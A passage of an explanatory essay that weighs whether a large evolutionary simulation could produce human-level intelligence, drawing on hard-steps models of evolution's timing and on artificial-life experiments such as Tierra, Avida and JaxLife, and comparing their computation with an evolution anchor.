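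It is also unclear whether these animals' brains could develop much further. Chess programs beat every human at chess, but improving one would not turn it into a general intelligence. A crow's abilities look much more general, but they may also depend on methods that cannot get close to human-level intelligence.

No other living species has human-level intelligence, but this isn't strong evidence that the last step to it was hard, because the first species to take that step may prevent others from following. Humans have caused mass extinctions and now occupy the niche that a second tool-making species would need. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. Researchers still dispute whether our species caused the Neanderthals' extinction.

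### Brain size before and after the dinosaurs

One objection to the evidence from crows and elephants is that brains stopped growing relative to bodies, or even shrank, throughout the age of the dinosaurs, and began growing again only after an asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago. If so, crows, elephants and humans all owe their intelligence to the same accident, which had to be severe enough to kill off the dinosaurs but mild enough to spare some birds and mammals.

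Newer fossil evidence contradicts much of this. Scans of fossil skulls show that Early Jurassic relatives of mammals had larger brains for their size than their ancestors did. Some small feathered dinosaurs had relative brain sizes similar to those of early birds. After the impact, mammals' relative brain size fell for roughly ten million years because their bodies grew faster than their brains. Large brains then appeared separately in several lineages.

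The objection still has some force, because there is no good evidence that any land animal was as intelligent as a crow or an ape before the impact. Crows and elephants may therefore be less independent of us, as examples of intelligence evolving, than the dates of our common ancestors suggest. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes a trend toward larger relative brain size over the past 60 million years, but only in certain mammal lineages, and notes that the longest-surviving lineages on Earth have survived without general intelligence.

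Octopuses evolved in the sea, where the death of the dinosaurs probably mattered less. Their soft brains rarely fossilize, so it is hard to check when they became large. If evolution needs an occasional catastrophe, simulators can cause one with almost no extra computation by deleting the dominant animals.

### Carter's three time intervals

Nothing with human-level intelligence seems to have lived on Earth before humans. An earlier species of that kind might have been the one asking these questions instead of us, so the informative fact is how late the first success came. The physicist Brandon Carter based an argument on this in 1983, and revised it in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). He compared three intervals:

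- the average time that intelligent observers would take to evolve on a planet like ours if they had unlimited time
- the time they actually took, about 4 billion years
- the time for which the Earth can support life, about 5.5 billion years by the estimate Shulman and Bostrom used

Nobody knows how long the first interval is. It depends on biology, while the third depends mostly on the Sun, so Carter saw no reason to expect them to be similar. The first is therefore probably either much shorter or much longer than the third.

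If intelligence typically took much less time to evolve than a planet stays habitable, it should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it typically took much longer, most planets like ours would never produce intelligence, and the few that did would often do so late in their habitable period, as happened here. Carter concluded that intelligent life is probably very rare.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) tested the premise that unrelated timescales seldom match. One test compared the length of the Earth's year, which depends on gravity, with the half-lives of 3,000 radioactive nuclides, which depend on nuclear forces. Only 38 half-lives were close enough to a year to count as exceptions. Across three such tests, the premise held about 97% of the time. But half-lives range from tiny fractions of a second to far longer than the age of the universe, so close matches are bound to be rare.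 Carter's argument assumes that the possible waiting times for intelligence cover a similarly wide range.

### Hanson's locks

Carter proposed that evolution had to pass one or more hard steps. *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998) showed why we can't tell how hard these steps were from when they happened. In its example, a person has one hour to open five locks by guessing at random. The locks have one to five dials with ten numbers each, and take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open.

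Only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and we hear only about the successes. In one successful attempt, the times from shortest to longest were 0.00491, 0.0865, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two shortest are probably for the two easiest locks. The other three are nearly equal, although one of the remaining locks is a hundred times harder than another. If the hardest lock took a million years on average, successes would be about 90 million times rarer, but the times in successful attempts would hardly change.

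The mathematics is fairly simple. Suppose a step has a small, constant chance λ of happening per unit of time. The chance that it has happened by time t is then about λt. For two steps that must happen in order, the chance is about λ₁λ₂t²/2, because only half of all pairs of dates put the steps in the right order. For n steps it is about

λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ / n!

so the chance of finishing by time t grows as tⁿ.

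The λs determine how many planets succeed, but they have almost no effect on when the steps happen on those planets. On successful planets, the dates of the steps are distributed like n points placed at random on a line of length T, the habitable period. The points divide the line into n + 1 gaps, each with an average length of T/(n + 1), so hard steps tend to be evenly spaced, however much they differ in difficulty. The last gap is the time left for life after the final step.

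### How the time left limits the number of steps

A planet that completes many hard steps within its habitable period will usually do so near the end of that period. With n hard steps, the chance that a successful planet finishes within the first fraction f of the period is fⁿ. Shulman and Bostrom report Hanson's calculation that with seven steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as the Earth did. This is about 0.8⁷, since roughly 80% of the Earth's habitable period has passed. The other figures below use the same formula and assume that 4.4 billion years have passed.

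| Hard steps | 1.1 billion years left | 1.8 billion years left | 5 billion years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 71% | 47% |
| 3 | 51% | 36% | 10% |
| 7 | 21% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 7% | 1.6% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.00003% |

If our evolution had required a hundred extremely improbable steps, the chance of completing them with 1.1 billion years left would be about one in five billion. So if the model is roughly right, our ancestors can't have depended on hundreds of extremely lucky events, and ordinary selection must have produced most of the changes that led to us.

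The timing is much less useful for choosing among small numbers of hard steps. If 80% of the habitable period has passed, intelligence is only twice as likely to arrive at about this point with four or five hard steps as with one.

The best-fitting number of hard steps is roughly the time already used divided by the time left, so it has changed with estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable. Carter at first expected the Earth to stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, about another 5 billion years, which suggested one or two steps. By 2007 the estimate had fallen to about 1 billion years, and Carter favored five steps, or six if life began on Mars. Hanson later cut the number to one or two in *Fewer Harder Steps*, after a new study estimated that the Earth would stay in the habitable zone for at least another 1.75 billion years. He also doubted that intelligence was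 a hard step, because brains seem to have grown fairly steadily rather than in one lucky jump.

Recent climate models mostly support a longer future for the biosphere. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024) estimates that land plants could survive for up to 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, which may imply fewer hard steps. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) found that seafloor weathering could shorten this, but that more than a billion years remains likely. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) used a more detailed three-dimensional model and got 1.35 to 1.87 billion years, depending on how plants cope with heat and scarce carbon dioxide. With 1.8 billion years left, the best-fitting number of hard steps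 is two or three.

If we already believe that success is extremely rare, fewer steps would mean that each must be harder, so intelligence would not be more common.

Shulman and Bostrom use the same model to argue that at most one hard step has occurred since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps and the last was the arrival of humans, the chance that any of the other six fell within the past 6 million years is less than 1%. The limit is much weaker for the 600 million years since nervous systems appeared. The chance that at least one earlier step fell in that period is about 59% with seven steps in all and 25% with three. The evidence from octopuses and crows is therefore more useful than the timing for most of that period.

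Mass extinctions complicate the calculation if they can undo a step, because success then depends on completing the later steps before the next catastrophe. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* adds this risk to Carter's model and finds that hard steps can then come in rapid clusters. Earlier estimates may therefore have counted too few hard steps, and the past 500 million years might contain several. Shulman and Bostrom thought that plausible rates of catastrophe would change the result only modestly, because longer periods still give more opportunities for success.

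### Estimating how rare intelligence is

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) turned Carter's argument into a statistical estimate. They modeled up to four transitions: the origin of life, of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei), of sexual reproduction, and of human language and intelligence. They assumed each had a constant but unknown chance of happening per unit of time.

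They began by assuming that the average wait for each transition could be anything from the time a fast bacterium needs to divide up to 10^10 billion years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. They then updated these estimates using dates from the fossil record, taking into account that we could only observe a planet where every transition had happened in time.

| Transitions in the model | Probability that a planet's chance of success exceeds 1%, before using the dates | The same, after using the dates | Probability that it exceeds 1 in 10^12, after using the dates |
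|---|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, eukaryotes and intelligence | 27% | 0.22% | 5.9% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

The dates make very short average waits implausible, because a transition that took a billion years probably doesn't take ten million on average. But as in the example of the locks, we can't tell from the dates whether the average wait is long or enormous. The probability we give to enormous waits therefore depends on our starting assumptions.

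Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked this by lowering the maximum wait they allowed. With all four transitions, they had to lower it to about 16 billion years before they assigned even 10% probability to planets having a better than one in ten chance of success. They considered such a low limit unrealistic, which is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the transitions. But a biologist who could explain well how one of them happened could justify a much lower limit.

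The most extreme published figures are also inconsistent with the stated limit on waiting times. With two transitions and a maximum wait of 10^10 billion years for each, a planet's chance of success could not be much below 10^-19. But for one such pair of transitions, the published results give a 32% probability that the chance is below 10^-24. Either the calculation allowed longer waits or it contained an error, so the tail of the estimate deserves little weight.

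Evidence that an evolutionary transition happened a second time, independently, would change the estimate of its difficulty far more than a new date for the first. Multicellular life arose more than 40 times, so it can't be extremely hard to evolve. Finding eukaryotes from 3 billion years ago would not rule out an average wait of more than 1,000 billion years for them to evolve. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that using the self-indication assumption (SIA) would reverse their result.

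Their conclusion is compatible with the evidence from clever animals, because none of their four transitions lies between the first nervous systems and crow-level minds. The rare events could all have come before nervous systems, or one could have come at the end, after crow-level minds.

### Waiting for oxygen

Carter assumed that the Earth had been suitable for intelligent life for most of its history. Mills and colleagues, whose reassessment appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025, argue that it was not. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that evolution had to wait for the environment to change. Oxygen is their main example:

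| Development | Oxygen needed, compared with today | When the air probably had enough |
|---|---|---|
| Eukaryotic cells | 0.001% to 0.4% | By about 2.2 billion years ago |
| Animals | Perhaps 0.1% to 1% | Disputed, but probably not before 2.2 billion years ago |
| Humans | 53% to 59% | Reliably from about 400 million years ago |
| Fire | About 88% | Around the same time |

On these figures, humans could have survived on Earth only during the last 9% of its history. Our late arrival would then reflect how long oxygen took to build up, and would not show that intelligence takes longer to evolve, on average, than the planet lasts.

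Mills and colleagues also give two explanations for why important transitions seem to have happened only once. The first organisms to make a transition may have taken the available resources or changed the environment so much that no other lineage could repeat it. Or the transition may have happened several times, with all but one of the lineages dying out.

Complex cells acquired chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis, directly from bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired something very similar around 100 million years ago. Only three such amoeba species are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them.

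Carter had already argued that because living things produced oxygen, its rise was either one of the hard steps or a consequence of one. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis had evolved, high oxygen may have been only a matter of time. They don't claim to have disproved hard steps, and they accept that the rise of oxygen may have been unlikely.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested the effect of a late rise in oxygen by making the last two transitions impossible until conditions were right. Short waits became more probable, but over 60% of the probability still went to chances of success below 1 in 10^12. Late oxygen therefore doesn't rule out hard steps, but the result is weak evidence that they existed because the starting assumptions already favored long waits.

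Hanson replied to Mills and colleagues in *Life Without Hard Steps?*. He granted that each transition could have depended on some condition being met first, but said this left two coincidences unexplained: the transitions are roughly evenly spaced, and the gaps between them are about as long as the time life has left. He also argued that without hard steps, something else has to explain why we see no other civilizations.

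The even spacing is weaker evidence for the hard-step model than it seems. Mills and colleagues list five popular candidates for hard steps. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and none is much shorter than half a billion. If five dates fell at random within 5.5 billion years, all four gaps would be at least half a billion years long only about 10% of the time, so the spacing is more regular than the model normally produces. Researchers have also used even spacing to choose the candidates, so it is not an independent test. If life has 1.8 billion years left, the average gap also matches the remaining time less closely.

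Astronomers may be able to settle part of this. If Mills and colleagues are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' argument suggests that planets around red dwarfs, small stars that can last a trillion years, are poor places for complex life. The extra time would make hard steps far more likely to happen there, yet we live near a shorter-lived star.

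### What a designer could change

Erdil noted that programmers do not have to reproduce lucky early events such as the origin of life. They can also leave out photosynthesis and write sexual reproduction in a few lines of code, but nobody knows how to code intelligence directly.

Suppose only one hard step remains, with an average wait of a trillion years under Earth-like conditions. The evolution anchor covers about 600 million years, so simulating the full wait would take around 1,700 times as much computation, or roughly 2 × 10^44 FLOP. The wait could also be a million times longer, and the timing of Earth's history would look almost the same. A designer would have to find conditions that made the step more likely, since running the simulation longer could quickly become impossible.

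If Mills and colleagues are right, one well-designed world might be enough. The designers could give it plenty of oxygen from the beginning, but skipping the wait from 600 to 400 million years ago would save at most a third of the anchor's computation. Most of the wait for oxygen happened before there were any neurons, and the anchor already leaves that period out. Finding out which other conditions mattered would be harder. Mills and colleagues list nutrients, temperature, salinity, ice ages and plate tectonics among the possibilities, and a simulation that left out one that mattered might stall regardless of its size.

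Their account also gives some evidence about how many hard steps came in the last part of the route. If the Earth became suitable for humans 400 million years ago and stays suitable for another 1.8 billion, we appeared 18% of the way through that period. If one hard step remained when the period began, 18% of the planets that succeeded would do so this early. With two steps, about 3% would, and with three, less than 1%. So if late oxygen explains our late arrival, there was probably at most one hard step during the 400 million years that a simulation would most need to repeat. But simulating even one could take more computing power than we have, because we can't tell from its date how hard it was.

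## What evolutionary simulations have produced so far

People have run small evolutionary simulations for decades, and none has produced anything close to human-level intelligence. That proves little, since every run has used a tiny fraction of the evolution anchor's compute. We can learn more from what each simulation contained, what it selected for and where it stopped improving.

### Parasites and stepping stones

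The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra in the early 1990s. Its world is a block of computer memory, and its creatures are short programs that copy themselves into free space, with occasional errors. They compete for memory and processor time instead of being scored, so those that copy themselves faster become more common. Ray wrote the first creature by hand. It had 80 instructions, 48 of which only marked places in the code, such as its beginning, end and copying routine (Ray 1995).

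A single mutation in these markers can produce a parasite. If an error turns the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end, the program measures its own length as 45 instructions and copies only those. Its offspring have no copying routine, but they can run a neighbor's. They also take less time to copy because they are short. Ray had not designed parasites into Tierra. In *Digital Evolution*, the physicist Christoph Adami called Tierra a proof of concept that computer programs can evolve. But the parasites succeeded by losing instructions, so they are not evidence that selection tends to produce greater ability.

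Adami later developed Avida, in which self-copying programs can earn extra processor time by performing logic functions. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to study how selection produces a function too complex to arise in one step. They chose EQU ("equals"), which compares two binary numbers and outputs 1 wherever their digits match and 0 wherever they differ, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which outputs 0 where both inputs are 1 and 1 everywhere else. EQU takes at least five NANDs in the right arrangement, and the shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions.

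Each population started with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but could not perform any logic function. It then evolved for nearly 16,000 generations, at the ancestor's rate of reproduction. Performing one of the two simplest functions doubled a program's processor time, and performing EQU multiplied it by 32. Six other functions earned rewards in between. The team then repeated the experiment with some of the rewards removed:

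| Functions that earned extra time | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The last group failed even though its populations tried an average of 2.15 × 10^7 different genomes, compared with 1.22 × 10^7 in the first group. There are about 8 × 10^26 possible sequences of 19 instructions, and without rewards for simpler functions, selection could not guide the search through them.

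The simpler functions worked as stepping stones because EQU could reuse their code. In the population that the team traced in detail, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and 22 of these also served simpler functions. No particular stepping stone was essential, since EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 reward schemes that did not reward one or two of the simpler functions. EQU also depended on a mutation that was harmful when it occurred. This mutation, the last before EQU appeared, more than halved the program's expected rate of reproduction, but EQU disappeared when the team reversed it.

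Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding the simpler functions, and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate forms. This is a good answer to a question about biology. The list of rewarded functions was also not especially contrived, because it covered every logic function of one or two inputs except repeating an input. But the experimenters knew in advance how difficult each function was and set the rewards accordingly, and nobody has a similar list for human-level intelligence.

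The result also suggests that a computation budget alone is a poor guide to whether a simulation will succeed. With roughly the same amount of computation, the chance of success was nearly one half under one set of rewards and close to zero under another. Zero successes in 50 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, so EQU might occasionally have evolved in larger runs without rewards for simpler functions.

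### Self-replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida both started from a self-copying program that somebody had written. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether self-copying programs would appear without one. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and ran them in a simple programming language in which only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. In each round, the computer joined strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and separated them again. A running program could overwrite itself and its partner, and there was no fitness function.

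Self-replicators took over the soup within about 16,000 rounds in 40% of runs. Only 3 of 1,000 runs had a takeover within 128 rounds, compared with 22% when the team planted one handwritten replicator, so replicators were rarely there from the beginning. Takeovers were about as common without random mutations, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other.

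A later study by some of the same researchers changes that picture. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognizes a replicator as soon as it appears, instead of waiting for it to take over. They then counted how many programs each method had to test, on average, to find the first one:

| How new programs arise | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Programs interact in the soup | 5 × 10^6 |
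| Every byte is drawn at random | 2.9 × 10^7 |
| Half the bytes are instructions, on average | 4.5 × 10^5 |
| The same, with one more useful byte made common | 9.4 × 10^4 |

Random sampling can therefore beat interaction by a factor of about 50, although a replicator still needs interaction to spread. Knierim and colleagues concluded that interaction between programs in this system is not an unusually powerful search method. But random sampling did better only after they adjusted the mix of bytes. With an unadjusted mix and mutations to one byte in 100, the search had to test 4.4 × 10^8 programs, nearly 90 times as many as the soup. The designers' choice of mix mattered more than the choice between interaction and random sampling.

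The programming language also affects whether replicators appear. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a variant of the language Forth in which a single instruction can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. No replicator appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with only one kind of instruction, even after billions of program runs. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they wrote by hand was 60 bytes long. They suspect that the length of the shortest replicator largely determines how likely one is to arise.

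Some soups kept changing after the first replicator took over. On a simulated Z80, a real microprocessor, several kinds of replicator often lived side by side until others with a better copying method replaced them. But the programs did nothing except copy themselves and compete for space. The experiments show that a simulation can begin without a handwritten ancestor, though this saves little work because an ancestor is easy to write.

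### Worlds without a set goal

Other simulations start with creatures that already have senses and neural networks, and leave them to survive on their own. In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) started from a version of the possibility claim, that a complete physical simulation of the Earth over billions of years could produce beings as capable as humans. Because nobody could run such a simulation, they skipped the evolution of bodies and basic perception and tried to build a world in which culture and technology could develop.

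JaxLife's agents live on a map whose cells produce energy. They can eat, move, reproduce, make land more fertile and send messages. Each agent has a neural network with memory, and its offspring receive a copy with random changes. The map also contains robots that agents can reprogram by sending them messages. Lu and colleagues proved that, on an unlimited map, these robots could carry out any computation.

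Lu and colleagues ran the simulation for 65,536 steps on one Nvidia A100 chip, with 128 agents and 32 robots. The agents began travelling along diagonal strips of land, which they made more fertile. The robots moved along the same strips and increased food production. The team describes this as rudimentary agriculture and tool use. Later the main strip collapsed and energy use fell. The paper also includes more impressive robots, which patrol, carry agents or pass signals along a chain, but the team programmed these itself to show what is possible in the simulated world.

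They measured communication by calculating how much an agent's actions would change if its incoming messages changed slightly. This sensitivity rose gradually during most runs. This shows that messages influenced behavior, but a meaningless noise that startled the agents could have raised it too.

Lu and colleagues varied the number of agents from 32 to 256 to see how complexity grows with computation. The smallest population produced no meaningful patterns, while larger ones produced the diagonal strips. But with 256 agents, energy use repeatedly rose and crashed as the agents exhausted their main source of food, and sensitivity to messages stayed near zero. More computation therefore increased some measures and not others. The experiment doesn't show a reliable trend, because the largest population was only eight times the smallest and results varied wildly with the starting conditions.

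*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes much larger simulations. The biggest worlds have over a million cells and more than 60,000 agents, each with its own neural network of about 22,500 weights. Agents need water, energy and a material called biomass, which they must collect before they can reproduce. Offspring inherit their parent's network with random changes, and the network then stays fixed for the agent's life.

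One set of experiments took place on a beach, with water on one side and dry land on the other. At first, agents in the water often wandered onto land and died there, leaving their biomass behind. This gradually starved the population in the water, but it also left a rich supply of food for any agent that could walk inland, eat and find its way back. The team called this behavior mining. They gave some populations a compass and ran each combination four times for up to two million steps:

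| World size in cells | With compass: runs with mining | With compass: extinctions | Without compass: runs with mining | Without compass: extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 512 × 512 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

In a further 192 runs, populations with a compass sensor began mining at about 35 times the rate of those without one. Enlarging the world from 128 × 128 to 512 × 512 made populations begin mining at six times the rate and cut the extinction rate by 96%.

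Bejjani and colleagues argued that a large world is more than a collection of small ones. To test this, they compared four large worlds with 64 small ones that had the same total area and initial population. All four large worlds developed mining, while the small ones often failed. But a 512 × 512 world has room for sixteen small ones, and a useful behavior that appears in one place can spread to the others. Even if only 30% of small worlds developed mining, sixteen independent ones would all fail only about once in 300 tries. The sixfold increase in the rate of mining is also smaller than the sixteenfold increase in area, although this may be partly because a local change takes longer to affect a large world's total. A new behavior is more likely to develop in a large world than in a small one, but the experiment doesn't show that large worlds produce more of it per unit of computation.

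Vision also helped. In the largest all-water worlds, agents that could see the cells around them maintained populations of about 63,000, compared with 23,000 for blind agents. The sighted agents moved less, ate more, and made about three kills for every four attacks. A wider view brought no clear benefit, probably because the agents had no memory and could do little with distant information.

The evolved behavior seems close to a reflex. On an island or an isthmus, an agent that walks straight east or west always reaches water, and every population with a compass survived there. No simple rule like this works around a lake or a channel, and three of the eight populations with a compass died out in those worlds.

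### Evolution that levels off

In one beach run that Bejjani and colleagues describe, the agents had cleared the land of biomass by step 200,000, and the population was largely stable for the remaining 1.8 million steps. Similarly, *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) observes that most artificial evolutionary systems have an initial burst of adaptation and then stagnate. Evolution that instead keeps producing new and more complex forms is called open-ended.

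*Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) investigated what keeps evolution going without a fitness function. It has a population of 512 agents whose genomes can grow or shrink, and longer genomes require more energy. One regulator tightens or relaxes the limits on survival to keep roughly 70% to 90% of the population viable. Another, loosely modeled on the immune system, thins out dominant lineages and brings back stored genomes when variety runs low.

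Seven of twelve Genesis runs remained active after Sharma removed the fitness function, meaning that at least a tenth of genetic changes typically lasted more than 500 generations. Removing either regulator raised the failure rate from 42% to over 90%, so both seem necessary in this system. But twelve runs leave the success rate uncertain, with a 95% interval of 30% to 82%. Genesis has no single score, but it still selects survivors by comparing their energy efficiency, resource gathering and stability. Sharma chose those qualities and so still has a large influence on what evolves.

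Activity did not bring lasting growth in complexity. Sharma measured complexity by how hard it was to compress a description of the agents' traits, and this measure leveled off between 140 and 155 in every successful run. A second experiment tested whether agents could exceed that range by changing their environment. In ten runs they could deposit a long-lasting chemical around them, and in ten sham runs they used the same energy but deposited nothing. Complexity was zero in both groups, so these populations never came near the earlier range, and the experiment is a poor test of what would let agents exceed it.

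The evolutionary simulations run so far have levelled off at very simple behavior. To produce human-level intelligence, evolution would have to get much further before levelling off, though it wouldn't have to continue forever.

### What counts as open-ended

Researchers disagree about how to define open-ended evolution, which makes it hard to tell whether a simulation has achieved it. Some require only that novelty keeps appearing, while others also require complexity to grow without a fixed limit (López-Díaz, Rivera Torres et al., 2025, *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*). The second definition needs a measure of complexity that works in every kind of system, and researchers have not agreed on one.

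The main existing measures have weaknesses. Evolutionary activity statistics track how long parts of a system persist, on the assumption that useful parts last. Researchers must decide in advance what the parts are, and the statistics can miss a part that takes on a new function. Lu and colleagues note that a simulation called Geb was the first said to pass a test based on these statistics, but they consider Geb relatively simple. A newer set of measures, MODES, includes some that make sense only in Avida.

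*TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation whose agents are language models, points to a more general difficulty. Most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, but an open-ended system should produce novelty that nobody anticipated. The chosen measure can also have little to do with intelligence. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a simulation by how different each image of it looks from earlier ones, so one that kept producing new visual patterns would do well.

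*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) provides an even clearer example of how a simulation can count as open-ended, by a reasonable definition, without making progress toward a mind. In its models, patterns of any size compete, and a fixed rule assigns each pattern an essentially arbitrary score. The higher-scoring pattern usually copies itself over the other. Because larger patterns can always be formed, there are always more scores to try. Some versions show growth in size with no apparent limit, but the patterns don't perceive anything or solve any problems.

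López-Díaz and colleagues proposed a measure of one aspect of open-ended evolution. It is zero for a system that settles into one repeating cycle and for pure noise, and higher for a system that keeps entering different long-lasting cycles.

### Proposed causes of levelling off

The simplest explanation is that the organisms run out of problems to solve. Once a population has adapted to fixed conditions, most further changes make it worse. Competitors that keep evolving could prevent this by changing the conditions. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* describes an Avida experiment in which parasites steal processor time from hosts that perform the same logic functions as the parasites, so hosts can gain by switching to more complex functions. But this world also had only nine logic functions, so the arms race could not keep leading to more complex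 ones indefinitely.

*Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (Turney, 2018) argues that variation, inheritance and selection are enough only for a limited kind of evolution. Many of the largest changes in the history of life joined separate organisms into a new whole. The ancestors of mitochondria, for instance, were free-living cells before they became parts of larger cells. Turney therefore adds three conditions: things must be able to merge, split, and evolve ways to make their parts cooperate. A program in Avida or an agent in JaxLife can't merge with another to form a larger individual.

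Turney tested these conditions by checking that they could account for fifteen major transitions in biology and culture. This is weaker than showing that a simulation with the same conditions would go through such transitions. He also set out to find what makes transitions possible rather than likely, and the budget for a simulation depends on how likely they are.

Sharma suspects that fixed physical laws are the problem and plans to let the laws of simulated worlds evolve too. Horiguchi and Sayama found that limiting competition to neighbors helped larger patterns evolve, because different areas could develop separately. In much bigger spaces, their model could suddenly switch from small patterns to runaway growth.

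The most abstract proposal concerns undecidability, which means that no single algorithm can correctly answer every case of some yes-or-no question. López-Díaz and colleagues cite a proof that open-ended evolution requires undecidability in certain systems with infinitely many possible states. Real computers have finitely many states, and reaching human-level intelligence takes only finitely many innovations, so we can't use the proof to predict whether a particular simulation will stop producing innovations too soon.

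These explanations are compatible, and none has yet led to a simulation that keeps gaining cognitive abilities.

### The highest ability so far

The highest cognitive ability that any simulation without pre-trained models has evolved is probably associative learning, in which a creature learns during its life that one thing goes with another. Lu and colleagues cite studies in which digital organisms evolved it. This goes further than mining on the beach, where the agents had no memory and so couldn't learn from experience. Real nematode worms can also learn associations, so this ability is near the start of the route from worm to human, and the simulations have not reproduced the rest of what a worm does.

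Avida's programs have also evolved a way to count their own steps. *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* reports that the researchers were not looking for this ability and found it a complete surprise. The counting is quite complex computation by Avida's standards, but the researchers still had to design new experiments to look for a flexible version.

Other researchers have evolved neural networks that play Atari games. This work ranks lower because the game supplies a score and skill at one game is a much narrower ability than learning. Someone could reasonably rank it higher, since some of the games are hard for people. Language models trained with evolution strategies don't belong in the comparison because they learned from human writing.

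The results so far are limited partly because of what researchers have tried to do. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025) notes that artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in computers and other artificial systems, rarely deals with higher cognition. The field's early enthusiasts expected a new class of artificial organisms within fifty to a hundred years, but its predictions have since become more modest.

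### Tiny runs or a missing ingredient

The table compares the estimated computation behind some of these results with the evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP. It counts each instruction of an evolved program as one FLOP. A real computer needs more than that to execute an instruction, but even a hundred times more would barely affect the comparison.

| Run | Operations | Share of the evolution anchor |
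|---|---|---|
| One Avida population | 10^10 | 10^-31 |
| One soup of random programs for 16,000 rounds, at most | 9 × 10^12 | 10^-28 |
| Bejjani and colleagues' largest world, neural networks only | 6 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^-26 |
| The same run, at the full capacity of its chip | 5 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^-22 |

The third row is the product of 63,000 agents, 22,529 weights per agent, two operations per weight and two million steps. The last row assumes that the H100 chip performed 10^15 FLOP/s throughout the roughly 14-hour run. Even on that generous assumption, the run used only as much computation as about five millionths of a second of evolution at Cotra's rate. JaxLife was smaller, with 128 agents and 65,536 steps, or about 1/15,000 as many agent-steps.

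Counting lives gives a similar gap. An Avida population of 3,600 programs had roughly 6 × 10^7 births, whereas Cotra's estimate implies about 10^31 worm lives.

One reading is that the runs are too small. We wouldn't expect five microseconds of natural evolution to produce a crow, so the runs' failure to produce one is little evidence against the budgeted claim. Larger worlds supported more reliable behavior in Bejjani and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could also do much larger runs on existing hardware. A run that used as much compute as the biggest reported language model training run, nearly 10^27 FLOP, would be about 20 million times larger than the run in the last row of the table.

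The other reading is that these simulations lack something that more computation won't supply. The main evidence is that their progress levels off long before the runs end. If the last 90% of a run adds little, a run ten times longer probably won't add much either. Avida's populations without stepping stones failed even though they tried more genomes than the successful ones. In some cases, what's missing is obvious. Bejjani and colleagues' agents have small networks of fixed size and no memory, so running the same design with 10^41 FLOP would almost certainly not produce human-level intelligence.

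The second reading better explains why the existing designs stopped where they did. Size may still matter, because an ingredient may work only in a large enough world. Bejjani and colleagues gave their agents deeper networks with more than three times as many weights. In 256 × 256 worlds, half of these populations died out, but in 512 × 512 worlds they all survived and learned to mine. A researcher who had tested only the smaller worlds might have concluded that the larger networks were a mistake.

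John (2026) reports in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* that the team behind that study is now working to spread its worlds across several chips. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, hopes for behavior like that of an octopus or a bird, but can't yet tell whether it would take an enormous world or a fairly small one with the right design.

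## How the claim could be tested before a full-scale run

Small runs that level off do not refute the claim that a large enough simulation could produce human-level intelligence, because a larger run is always possible. The only direct proof would be a run that had already produced it. A failed run should lower a person's confidence only to the extent that they expected a run of that size to succeed, so a useful test starts with a stated prediction.

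### Making the claim specific

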